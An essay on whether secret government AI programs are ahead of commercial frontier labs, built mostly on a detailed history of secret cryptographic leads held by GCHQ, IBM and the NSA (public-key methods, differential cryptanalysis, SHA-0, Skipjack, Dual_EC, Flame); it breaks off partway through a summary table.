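# Whether Secret State AI Programs Lead or Lag Commercial Frontier Labs

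## What it means for a secret state program to be ahead

A secret state AI program is AI work that a government agency or a military runs or directs, wholly or partly out of public view. Outsiders know little about how capable these programs are, and they disagree about whether one could be ahead of the frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models.

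People suspect that a state might be ahead largely because of two agencies with a long record in code-breaking. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. It also has the largest in-house research group in American intelligence, according to *The Cutting Edge of Classified* (2024), an episode of the NSA's own podcast. Mathematicians at its British counterpart, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), worked out public-key cryptography, now a foundation of secure internet traffic, before academics did. Both agencies work under classification, which legally restricts information to people with a government security clearance. For especially sensitive work, they also use compartmentalization, which limits access to cleared people who need the information for their task. As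 a result, neither outsiders nor most of the agencies' own staff can check what the agencies have.

### Measuring a lead

Lead time puts a number on the word "ahead". It is the date on which the public field reached some capability, minus the date on which the state had it:

lead time = date (public field) − date (state)

If an agency found a way to break a cipher in 1975 and academics found the same attack in 1985, the agency's lead time was ten years. If the academics had found it first, the lead time would be negative, meaning the agency lagged.

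A lead is easy to calculate once the capability is fixed, but a state could be ahead in any of four things. The first is knowledge of a method, where a handful of people know how to do something that nobody outside knows. Such knowledge takes little effort to keep and may fit in a short memo. The second is a working tool, which takes more effort because somebody has to turn the method into software or hardware that does a job reliably. The third is a trained general model that can write, program and reason about mathematics. This takes far more resources than a tool: chips, electricity, data and a skilled staff. The fourth is use in operations, where analysts or hackers rely on the technology in their daily work against real targets.

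A country can invent a technology and still fall behind in using it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Ben Buchanan, who was a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, gives the example of the tank. He recalls that the British and the French invented it late in the First World War but did not really know what to do with it, and that the Germans had worked that out by the start of the Second. Buchanan fears that American companies will invent AI but another country will be first to put it to military use. The gap between invention and use could also favor an agency that has never trained a model. Such an agency might be well ahead of everyone else in using AI to sort intercepted messages because it alone has the messages.

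Evidence that a program leads in one respect is weak evidence that it leads in another. The code-breaking agencies earned their reputation with methods and tools, but people who talk about a secret government AI usually mean a trained general model. That reputation bears only indirectly on whether such a model would be ahead of commercial ones.

### Three frontiers

AI also makes it harder to date when the public field reached a given capability. That date is fairly clear when the field consists of academics who publish their findings, but frontier labs keep some of their work secret. Besides their released models, they have unreleased ones that they keep internal or share with a few partners. A state program's lead or lag therefore has to be measured separately against each group of models.

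Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, gives an intelligence agency access in April and releases the model in July. In July the agency can look back on a three-month lead over the public. Against the lab it has a three-month lag. In general:

lead over the public = lead over the lab + time the lab held the model back

Here that is −3 + 6 = 3 months. The longer labs hold their models back, the further ahead of the public an agency with early access can be, even if it has built nothing. The lab's own date is the one that matters for whether states lead companies.

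There is good evidence that labs hold models back for a substantial time. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) reported that, as of August 2025, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 while keeping back another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the delay is for safety testing and some is for commercial reasons, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a lab whose rivals do not have it. Google's engineers, for instance, already had a coding assistant that the company trained on its proprietary data and did not sell. Delaney and Acharya expected the incentive to hold models back to grow as models improved, and thought that companies might never release some important systems.

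Fifteen months later, that expectation looks sound. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates. They described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest unreleased models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

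These sources are anonymous, some of them want the companies to slow down, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But some of the unreleased models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. The companies' spokespeople also did not contest the gap in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

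The US government's access to new commercial models puts it somewhere between the public and the labs. An executive order of June 2026 directed the NSA to run a secret benchmark of how well AI models can hack. Developers cannot opt out of that assessment and may never learn the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Giving the government a model before release is voluntary. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarized the purpose as giving the government an "early look" at certain powerful models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that this access can begin up to 30 days before wider release. A model may spend months inside a lab, so on that timetable alone the government would be about a month ahead of the public and well behind the company.

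Its actual position may be better than the timetable implies. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, has completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The agency's deputy director had already said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). But an agency that tests a developer's model learns what the model can do without necessarily receiving its parameters, the method behind it or permission to use it on a mission.

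### What a state program might consist of

State programs range from early access to training a general model from scratch with the government's own computers and researchers. Most people picture the second kind when they imagine a secret AI. It is the most direct way to surpass the labs in general ability, but also the most expensive and the hardest to hide.

A cheaper option is to secretly adapt a model that a company has built. This may be a commercial model used under a special agreement or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The agency can train it further on classified data or add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and divides up its work. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, says in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that Chinese researchers have adapted American open models for military use in this way. An adapted model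 gets most of its general ability from the original model. But in a narrow task, such as finding flaws in one type of military radio, it could well be better than anything a lab has, because the lab has neither the data nor a reason to try.

The third form is privileged access, in which the company keeps the model and lets an agency use it before, or instead of, the public. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the NSA was among a few agencies with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company was holding back because of its hacking abilities. An agency in that position is ahead of nearly everyone except the company, but it can lose its access. By late June, parts of the NSA had lost access to a successor model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after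 White House imposes limits*).

A single agency can do all of these at once, using its own small model for one job, an adapted open-weight model for another and a company's best model for the rest. The NSA could both use Claude and have secret AI, and neither would mean that it is ahead of Anthropic.

### Who believes what

The official best placed to know whether the state is ahead has spoken as though the technology surprised him. Gilbert Herrera, who became head of the NSA's Research Directorate in 2021, said in an interview five months after ChatGPT's release that AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected" (The Record, *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech*, 2023). He had worked with AI for some time but hadn't believed it could help with research, and he was beginning to change his mind. He said the directorate's job was partly to be the agency's eyes and ears in universities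 and industry, and partly to protect it from technological surprise.

About a year later, Herrera told the trade publication MeriTalk that ChatGPT had been "a fundamental change in AI" because it could do things normally expected of a person but not of earlier machine learning. He also said that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are very expensive to build but very cheap to use. He said the agency's own research covers mathematics, cybersecurity, advanced computing, communications engineering, and AI and data science.

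Herrera's account is modest evidence against a secret NSA lead in general models in 2023. He volunteered that he had been wrong when he didn't have to, and his account is consistent with an agency that was following industry in this field. But an official protecting a secret model might well express the same astonishment. We can infer little from it about 2026, because an agency could have started something new by then.

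Buchanan reaches a similar view from the history of funding. In the ChinaTalk interview, he calls AI probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come "almost exclusively" from the private sector. Companies may have done much of the work on nuclear weapons and space, he says, but the government was "cutting the check". Defense and intelligence officials would tell him that of course they did AI and had funded research in it in the 1980s. Buchanan thought this missed the point, which was how quickly the agencies could get a new Gemini or Claude into their classified work after its release. This suggests a government that is behind in adoption and has no better model of its own.

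His testimony has limits. Buchanan says he never worked in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and he advises Anthropic and other AI companies. He might not have known about a sufficiently compartmentalized program, though it would have been harder to hide from him because his job at the White House was to coordinate AI policy across the government.

Few prominent people argue the opposite, but many believe it privately. *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with the view typical of people in AI, that the labs have the best models. It then reports that some people outside the field think the US government probably has better ones. They cite the NSA as a precedent. The agency has long employed many mathematicians, and it can read everything outsiders publish without having to publish anything itself, so it should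 know whatever the public knows plus whatever it has found alone. VandeHei adds that much of the world's most advanced code-breaking happens at the agency's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, where tens of thousands of people work and some of the best tools have long been highly classified.

An anonymous commenter in the LessWrong discussion accepts the precedent of the NSA's lead in cryptography but argues that it doesn't carry over to AI. The commenter says that in the last century the NSA had by far the most resources in cryptography, the first pick of the talent and a big head start, that outside inventors often had to disclose their work to it, and that none of this is true of AI. The commenter calls the chance that any government has independently built something close to the labs' models "very small", since the computing power is hard to hide and the talent hard to get. Agencies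 might be ahead in very narrow areas, such as lab models with extra training for breaking into systems, though the commenter doubts even this. The commenter thinks agencies are much more likely to have access to less restricted versions of lab models, but doesn't count that as being ahead. The comment isn't evidence of what the NSA has, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Agencies also gain less from reading all the public research than they used to, now that the labs keep their best work to themselves too.

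Outsiders can no longer easily tell whether the NSA is ahead even in cryptography, its specialty. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The news "spooked" the NSA, and the administration asked the labs to pause that work. The NSA could have been alarmed because the mathematics was new to it, or because it had known the mathematics for years and feared, as some intelligence officials did, that China might steal it from a company.

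## Two secret discoveries in cryptography: public-key methods and differential cryptanalysis

GCHQ's invention of public-key cryptography was one of two important secret discoveries of the 1970s. The other was differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, which a team at IBM found and kept secret after talking to the NSA. Participants have since described both discoveries in enough detail to date the leads and to see what the secret side did with them.

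### The problem of sharing keys

In the 1960s, the sender and recipient of a coded message had to share a secret key in advance, which one used to scramble the message and the other to unscramble it. Somebody had to carry the key between them, because an enemy might be listening to the line. The number of keys also grows much faster than the number of users. A thousand people who each want a private key with every other person need 499,500 keys. According to *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech Hannigan (2016) gave as GCHQ's director, the agency began looking for an alternative because of the cost of distributing keys during the Cold War.

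For a long time nobody looked very hard for a way to encrypt messages without a shared secret. James Ellis, who worked in the part of GCHQ that makes codes for the British government, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that it seemed obvious to everyone, himself included, that the recipient would then be no better placed than an eavesdropper. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell telephone company, which proposed that the recipient of a phone call add noise to the line while the caller speaks. An eavesdropper hears only noise, but the recipient knows what he added and can subtract it. The two people need no shared secret beforehand because the recipient takes part in the scrambling. Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way. He writes that the question came to him in bed one night and that the proof that it was possible took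 a few minutes.

The proof, which he circulated inside GCHQ in January 1970, uses three enormous look-up tables that anyone may own, including the enemy. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry, x, over the open line. The sender looks up x together with the message p in the second table and sends back the entry, z. The recipient then looks up z together with k in the third table, which is constructed so that the entry is always p. An eavesdropper sees x and z but not k. If the entries in the first table are in random order, the only way to get from x back to k is to search the table, which might have 2^100 entries, or about a million trillion trillion.

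No one could build such tables, so GCHQ needed a calculation that would do the same job. The agency's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not think of a way to implement it. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem from 1970 to 1973 without useful results, as Cocks (2008) recounts in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*. Clifford Cocks found the answer in 1973, within six weeks of joining the agency. A mentor described the problem to him one afternoon in purely mathematical terms, and he worked out the basis of a method overnight. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he hadn't realized how many people had already tried, some of whom had thought the idea was crazy.

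### Cocks's method in small numbers

The method relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. It also uses remainders, with "a mod n" meaning the remainder when a is divided by n. Cocks (1973) sets out the method in about a page in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*.

The recipient picks two primes, P and Q, and openly sends their product N. With P = 7 and Q = 11, N is 77. (Neither prime may divide the other minus one, and these pass: 7 does not divide 10, and 11 does not divide 6.) The sender turns the message into a number C smaller than N, multiplies C by itself until there are N copies, and sends the remainder after division by N:

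D = C^N mod N

N is therefore both the modulus and the exponent. If N is 77 and the message is 2, the sender computes 2^77, a 24-digit number, and divides it by 77. The remainder, 18, is the encrypted message, so an eavesdropper sees 77 and 18.

To decrypt, the recipient needs two more numbers, which are easy to find for anyone who knows the primes:

- P′ = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21, which leaves 1 on division by Q − 1 = 10.
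- Q′ = 5, because 11 × 5 = 55, which leaves 1 on division by P − 1 = 6.

The recipient then works out the message separately for each prime:

18^3 mod 11 = 5,832 mod 11 = 2

18^5 mod 7 = 1,889,568 mod 7 = 2

The only number below 77 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11 and when divided by 7 is 2, the original message.

This works because, by a theorem of Fermat's, the tenth power of any number not divisible by 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The remainders of successive powers therefore repeat every ten steps, so 2^77 leaves the same remainder as 2^7. Cubing 2^7 gives 2^21, or 2^10 × 2^10 × 2, which leaves a remainder of 2. Remainders on division by 7 repeat in the same way, but every six steps.

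The eavesdropper would need the 3 and the 5, and finding them requires knowing 10 and 6, and hence the primes. This is easy with 77, which is quickly factored. But Cocks estimated that the work of encrypting and decrypting grows roughly with the square or cube of the logarithm of N, while the work of factoring grows with the fourth root of N. For a 200-digit N, that is about a hundred million steps for the people communicating and 10^50 for the eavesdropper. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factor, so today's keys are longer.

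In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published essentially the same method, now known as RSA after their initials. Their version has a separate exponent, e, which the recipient announces along with N. As Ellis points out, Cocks's method is the special case in which e equals N. RSA also allows a small e, which makes encryption much faster.

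### Key exchange and the length of the lead

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, came up with two more schemes. The first is like sending a box back and forth with two padlocks. The sender locks the message in the box and sends it. The recipient adds a second lock and returns it, the sender removes the first lock and sends it again, and the recipient removes the second. Williamson (1974) noted a drawback in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*: the two sides transmit three bits for every bit of message, compared with two in Cocks's method.

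His second scheme, from the autumn of 1974, is simpler. It gives two people a shared number to use as the key for an ordinary cipher, rather than sending a message itself. Suppose they openly agree on the base 2 and the modulus 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2^3 mod 11 = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2^4 mod 11 = 5. The first person raises 5 to the power 3, the second raises 8 to the power 4, and both get a remainder of 4 after dividing by 11. With a large modulus, an eavesdropper who has seen both transmitted numbers has no practical way to work out the shared one.

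Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman reached the same scheme in California without knowing about this. Secrecy played a small part in their meeting. Diffie recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that when he visited IBM in 1974, the head of its mathematics group told him a secrecy order prevented him from saying much. The man suggested that Diffie look up Hellman, whom he hadn't been able to tell anything either.

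With those dates, the lead times are as follows:

| Discovery | GCHQ | Public field | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years 5 months |
| A working method based on factoring | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Autumn 1974 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 2 years |

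The length of GCHQ's lead depends on which dates are compared. Cocks dates Diffie and Hellman's first paper to January 1976, months before the conference at which they presented it, which would shorten the lead on the idea to six years. Williamson did not write up the key exchange until August 1976, so if only written documents count, GCHQ was ahead on that method by just three months.

GCHQ's lead shrank because outsiders moved faster once they had asked the question. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while outsiders took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. Any mathematician could read that paper and work on the problem, whereas GCHQ had to wait for the right recruit. An agency that is years ahead on an idea may therefore be only months ahead on what follows from it, if outsiders are more numerous and can build on one another's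 work.

The outsiders were ahead on one important problem, authentication. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so the recipient can't tell who sent a message, and an impostor can pass off his own key as somebody else's. GCHQ worried about this. When Ellis saw Diffie and Hellman's first paper, he remarked that they were where he had started in 1969, but according to Cocks, the paper also showed Ellis a solution to authentication. Ellis wrote in his history that nobody in the closed community had anticipated the knapsack schemes, another family of public-key methods that academics proposed in the late 1970s, although those turned out to be weak.

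GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret until December 1997, 27 years after Ellis's proof and two decades after outsiders had published its important results. It disclosed the work because Cocks was about to give a talk on the subject and the agency expected awkward questions about his earlier research. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that GCHQ released six papers written between 1970 and 1987.

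There is little doubt about GCHQ's claim to priority, although the agency made it 20 years late and based it on its own files. Diffie accepted it. When the news broke, the cryptographer Matt Blaze wrote that he had occasionally heard people from the intelligence world use GCHQ's term, "non-secret encryption" (Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). Cocks also says that rumors had been circulating for years.

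It is unclear how typical the case is. Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal such work only once further secrecy has no benefit, so outsiders mostly know about leads that have already ended. Agencies also have little reason to announce the discoveries they missed.

### Why GCHQ made little use of it

GCHQ seriously considered using public-key encryption but decided against it because its computers were too slow. Cocks told *Chalkdust* that the method would have required special hardware and would have been very slow even then. The purpose was to save money on keys, so there was no point in an expensive replacement. The engineers liked Williamson's key exchange best, and the title of his 1976 paper, *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, shows that cost was the obstacle. Cocks still thinks the decision was correct at the time.

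The agency also had no pressing need for the method's most valuable feature, which is that strangers can use it. Soldiers and diplomats belong to organizations that can send out keys in advance, though this is tedious. In 1973 there were no online shops, whose customers have no such organization to give them keys. Cocks says that hardly anyone outside government used cryptography then, and that he didn't foresee where the technology would go.

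Diffie was thinking about a different problem, which he describes in ITAS's *Interview with Whitfield Diffie*. The people who ran shared computers would hand over a user's files if a court demanded them, and Diffie wanted protection that did not depend on trusting anyone else. His problem was much closer to the ones ordinary users would have on the internet.

Slow computers still delayed practical use after public-key methods were published. Cocks dates the first experimental hardware to about 1980 and the first commercial products to about 1985, eight years after RSA and twelve after his own note. He lists among them the STU-III, a secure telephone for the US government, so large-scale government use seems to have begun at about the same time as commercial use. This is not quite certain, because Ellis declined to discuss specific applications and GCHQ had shared the idea with allied agencies.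 But there is no sign that the early discovery gave any state a working system years before everyone else.

Meanwhile, publication had exposed the new methods to experts who tried to break them. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a knapsack scheme in 1978, which hid a message in a sum of numbers. The underlying problem is hard in general, but Shamir showed in 1982 how to get around it in this case. Other researchers found that RSA could fail if users chose certain small exponents, and in 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a computer's calculations. Designers learned from these attacks which schemes to drop and how to build the others safely. GCHQ's small group could not have scrutinized the methods as thoroughly on its own, and banks and software companies could hardly have relied on a method that no outsider could check.

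By the time the internet needed public-key cryptography in the 1990s, there were products, standards and a large community of experts. Netscape's SSL, which protected early web payments, dates from 1994. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a short biography, describes the ideas that Diffie and Hellman published as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. The biography also acknowledges GCHQ's earlier work, but nobody built the internet's security on that work because nobody outside knew of it. Cocks learned that others had found his method when he read a feature about it in *Scientific American*.

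GCHQ was thus ahead in knowledge but not in use, and the discovery had required only a few people and a page of mathematics.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The other secret was an attack, and the people who knew it did use it, to make a cipher stronger. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and its central computer. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. The NSA gave IBM technical advice on the design. IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected it contained a secret weakness. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained in IBM's research journal why those reasons had been withheld (Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*).

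DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, using a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round takes half of those bits, combines them with some of the key bits and feeds the result, six bits at a time, into eight S-boxes. An S-box is a small fixed table that replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that simple algebra can't undo, so the cipher's security depends on them.

Someone who tries to follow a single message through the rounds soon gets lost, because unknown key bits come in at every stage. Differential cryptanalysis instead follows a pair of messages and keeps track only of the difference between them. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in particular bits and gets the target machine to encrypt both. DES adds the key with an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Both messages meet the same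 key K, so it cancels out:

(X ⊕ K) ⊕ (X* ⊕ K) = X ⊕ X*

The attacker therefore knows the difference that arrives at an S-box without knowing the key.

What comes out of the S-box is less certain, but some differences are much more likely than others. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, tabulated this for every S-box. Take the first box and pairs of inputs that differ by 110100, meaning in their first, second and fourth bits. There are 64 such pairs, counting both orders. If the box spread them evenly over the 16 possible output differences, each would occur four times. The actual counts are:

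| Output difference | 0001 | 0010 | 0011 | 0100 | 0111 | 1000 | 1101 | 1111 | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 8 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

A quarter of the pairs give 0010, and half of the possible differences never occur.

An attacker can use this unevenness to recover the key. Suppose the attacker knows that the two values about to be combined with six unknown key bits are 000001 and 110101, and that the outputs of the S-box differ by 1101. Only eight inputs to the box can produce that output difference, so only eight of the 64 possible values for the key bits fit. A second pair, 100001 and 010101, with an output difference of 0011, leaves six candidates. Only 010111 and 100011 are on both lists. These two differ by 110100, the same difference as between the values in each pair, so the attacker needs a pair with another difference to decide between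 them.

Against all 16 rounds the attacker has to predict how a difference will develop through most of the cipher. The usual way is to find a likely change in one round, then a likely change in the next, and multiply the probabilities. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found for DES disturbs three neighboring S-boxes in every other round and cancels out in between. It survives each disturbed round with a probability of

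7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234

The attacker can skip a few rounds at either end, but the pattern still has to hold for about twelve rounds, or six repetitions. The chance of that is 1 in 234^6, or about 1 in 160 trillion. Most pairs fail and suggest wrong keys more or less at random, but the rare successful pairs all point to the right one.

Biham and Shamir's full attack needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker. In theory, this was better than trying the keys, which takes up to 2^55 attempts, but it was impractical because the attacker would have to get the target's own machine to encrypt all of those messages, more than a thousand trillion bytes of text.

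### What IBM knew

DES held up well because its designers had prepared for this attack. Coppersmith writes that the IBM team knew of differential cryptanalysis, which it called the "T attack", by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One of their rules was that, for any input difference, no more than a quarter of the pairs could give the same output difference. The 16 out of 64 in the table above is at that limit. Another rule limited the probability of the three-box pattern. Biham and Shamir showed that DES with random S-boxes is very easy to break, and that changing even a single entry in one box can weaken it.

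According to Coppersmith, IBM decided after discussions with the NSA that explaining the design would reveal the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and that the United States would then lose an advantage over other countries. This suggests that the NSA already knew of the attack, though he does not say when or how the agency learned of it. IBM's researchers also had the method, so the state did not hold the lead alone, and its contribution was to discourage them from publishing. In a recent parallel, the administration asked AI labs in 2026 to pause some of their mathematical work.

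Public researchers caught up around 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, began their work in Israel in 1988. Sean Murphy used the method against a Japanese cipher in a 1990 paper, and Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* soon showed that it could break versions of DES with up to 15 of its 16 rounds faster than trying every key. Counting from 1974, the secret lead was about 16 years, or longer if the NSA had the attack before IBM did. Either way, it was far longer than any of GCHQ's leads in public-key cryptography. Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Coppersmith told them that his team had known about the attack all along. When they asked whether it was the strongest attack on DES that the team knew of, he refused to answer.

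Unlike GCHQ, IBM used its secret at once, in a cipher that banks around the world came to depend on. Outsiders began to benefit from the knowledge 13 years before they learned it. The design also revealed part of the secret, and academics worked out several of the design rules by studying the published S-boxes. But an unusually strong cipher published without an explanation looks much like one with a deliberately hidden weakness, and people argued for years about whether IBM's had one.

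### An uneven lead

The lead in attacking ciphers did not extend to every method. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Japan presented a different one, linear cryptanalysis. It looks for a few bits of the message, the encrypted text and the key whose sum is even slightly more or less often than half the time. With enough examples, an attacker can use this small bias to learn something about the key. Matsui needed 2^47 examples for the full DES (Matsui (1994), in *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*). Biham and Shamir needed about as many, but their attacker has to choose the messages, while Matsui's only has to know them.

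IBM had taken some care here. One of its rules required that no single output bit of an S-box come too close to a simple sum of input bits. But as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team did not have a stronger rule that also covered combinations of output bits. The order of the S-boxes suggests a similar gap. Matsui (1995), in *On correlation between the order of S-boxes and the strength of DES*, found that the order was good against differential cryptanalysis but very weak against linear cryptanalysis. Rearranging the same eight boxes would have made DES stronger.

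Designers who knew of the linear attack would probably have made such an easy improvement. Most likely, IBM's team did not know of it and public researchers discovered it first. The NSA could in theory have known and said nothing, because it also wanted to read other people's messages. But it would have gained almost nothing by leaving the weakness in, since an attack that requires 140 trillion known messages encrypted under one key would have been of little use to eavesdroppers in the 1970s.

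## How NSA's lead in code-breaking narrowed

The secret lead in differential cryptanalysis lasted about 16 years. In the cases that have come to light since, the lead was usually a few years at most, and in some the NSA seems to have had none. The dates are less certain than those of the 1970s discoveries because no insider has explained these cases as Cocks and Coppersmith explained theirs. Outsiders have had to infer the dates from changes in standards, captured malware and leaked documents.

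### SHA-0, Clipper and Skipjack

The clearest sign of NSA's lead in the 1990s is a small repair to a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures cover only the fingerprint, so anyone who can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can move a signature from a harmless document to a harmful one. In 1993 the US government published the Secure Hash Algorithm, an NSA design now known as SHA-0. Its fingerprints are 160 bits long, so finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 attempts.

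SHA-0 cuts a message into blocks of sixteen 32-bit words and expands each block to eighty words, one for each step of the calculation. Each new word is the XOR of four earlier ones. XOR treats every bit position separately, so at this stage a change to the fifth bit of one word can alter only the fifth bit of later words. SHA-1, the April 1995 revision, rotates each new word by one bit, which spreads a change across positions. The NSA did not explain what was wrong with the original.

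Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, who worked at a French military electronics center, offered a likely explanation in August 1998. They changed one bit in one step and used changes in the next five steps to cancel its effect. SHA-0 does not mix bit positions when it stretches a block into eighty words, so they could find a pattern of such changes that fitted all eighty. Their attack needed about 2^61 attempts, half a million times fewer than trial and error, and it does not work against SHA-1.

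In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), the mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes think the NSA probably changed SHA-0 because it had already found the attack. If so, the agency was ahead by at least three years and four months. But the agency might have noticed the lack of mixing and repaired it as a precaution, without working out a full attack. The repair also didn't prevent academics from finding a shortcut against SHA-1 in 2005.

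An outsider had meanwhile found a flaw in another NSA design. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and data but let the police decrypt them with a court order. Each chip sent a 128-bit field containing the session's key in a form that only the government could unlock, and the receiving chip worked only if a 16-bit checksum in that field was correct. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, pointed out that there were only 65,536 possible checksums, so a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one and then send data that the police could not unlock. The search took less than an hour on average, which was too slow for phone calls but practical for email and stored files. The NSA may have known of the flaw and thought it tolerable, but a longer checksum would have prevented it.

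Clipper used a secret NSA cipher, Skipjack, which the agency declassified in June 1998. Within months, Biham, Shamir and their colleagues had found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds that was faster than trying every key. They had developed a variant of differential cryptanalysis that looks for differences that can never occur partway through the cipher. If a guess at part of the key produces such a difference, the guess is wrong. The researchers also found that if three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations were removed, an attacker could break it in seconds on a personal computer.

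The NSA had been working on Skipjack since the 1980s, yet a few academics came within one round of breaking it in their first months with the design. The full cipher survived, so the NSA may have known exactly how many rounds it needed, or it may have been lucky.

### Dual_EC and Flame

The NSA's next known success, a random number generator called Dual_EC, relied on a hidden number rather than on better mathematics. Dual_EC uses elliptic curves, which in cryptography are large sets of points with a rule for adding any two points to get a third. Adding a point P to itself k times gives kP. A computer can calculate kP quickly even if k has more than 70 digits, but finding k from P and kP is extremely hard. This is the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, and it protects a key in much the same way as the secret exponents in Williamson's key exchange.

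The Dual_EC standard, which the US government published in June 2006, specified two points, P and Q, without explaining where they came from. The generator holds a secret number, s. In each round it takes its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. Suppose that whoever chose the points had picked k first and set Q = kP. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output and undo the multiplication by k:

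(1/k) × sQ = (1/k) × skP = sP

This reveals the next secret number and hence all later output, including any encryption keys made from it.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft drew attention to the possible back door in August 2007. Koblitz and Menezes point out that a patent application by the company Certicom had described how a court could hold k for use with search warrants. Few people worried, because the generator was roughly a thousand times slower than the alternatives and hardly anyone seemed likely to use it. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, confirmed the back door. Three months later Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA did not deny the payment, but said it would never take a bribe to weaken its customers'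 protection.

Outsiders thus understood the method within 14 months of the standard, but they still did not have k. An agency can keep this kind of advantage for as long as people use its generator, even if it knows no mathematics that academics don't.

Academics published a way to forge certificates before the makers of the Flame malware forged theirs. Security researchers identified Flame in May 2012, mainly on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Microsoft update, with a certificate forged through a collision in MD5, an old hash function. Marc Stevens and two colleagues had shown in 2007 how to produce a collision between two files with different, meaningful beginnings. In 2008 Stevens and others used the technique to forge a certificate, and they published the details in 2009. Flame's certificate dates from February 2010.

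Stevens later found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. They evidently had capable cryptanalysts of their own, who may have known the method before 2007. *The Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame with the NSA's involvement, but neither government has acknowledged this.

| Case | State had it by | Public field | Lead time | What is inferred |
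|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | About 1990 | About 16 years | That the NSA knew, as well as IBM |
| Weakness in SHA-0 | April 1995 | August 1998 | At least 3 years 4 months | That the NSA had an attack |
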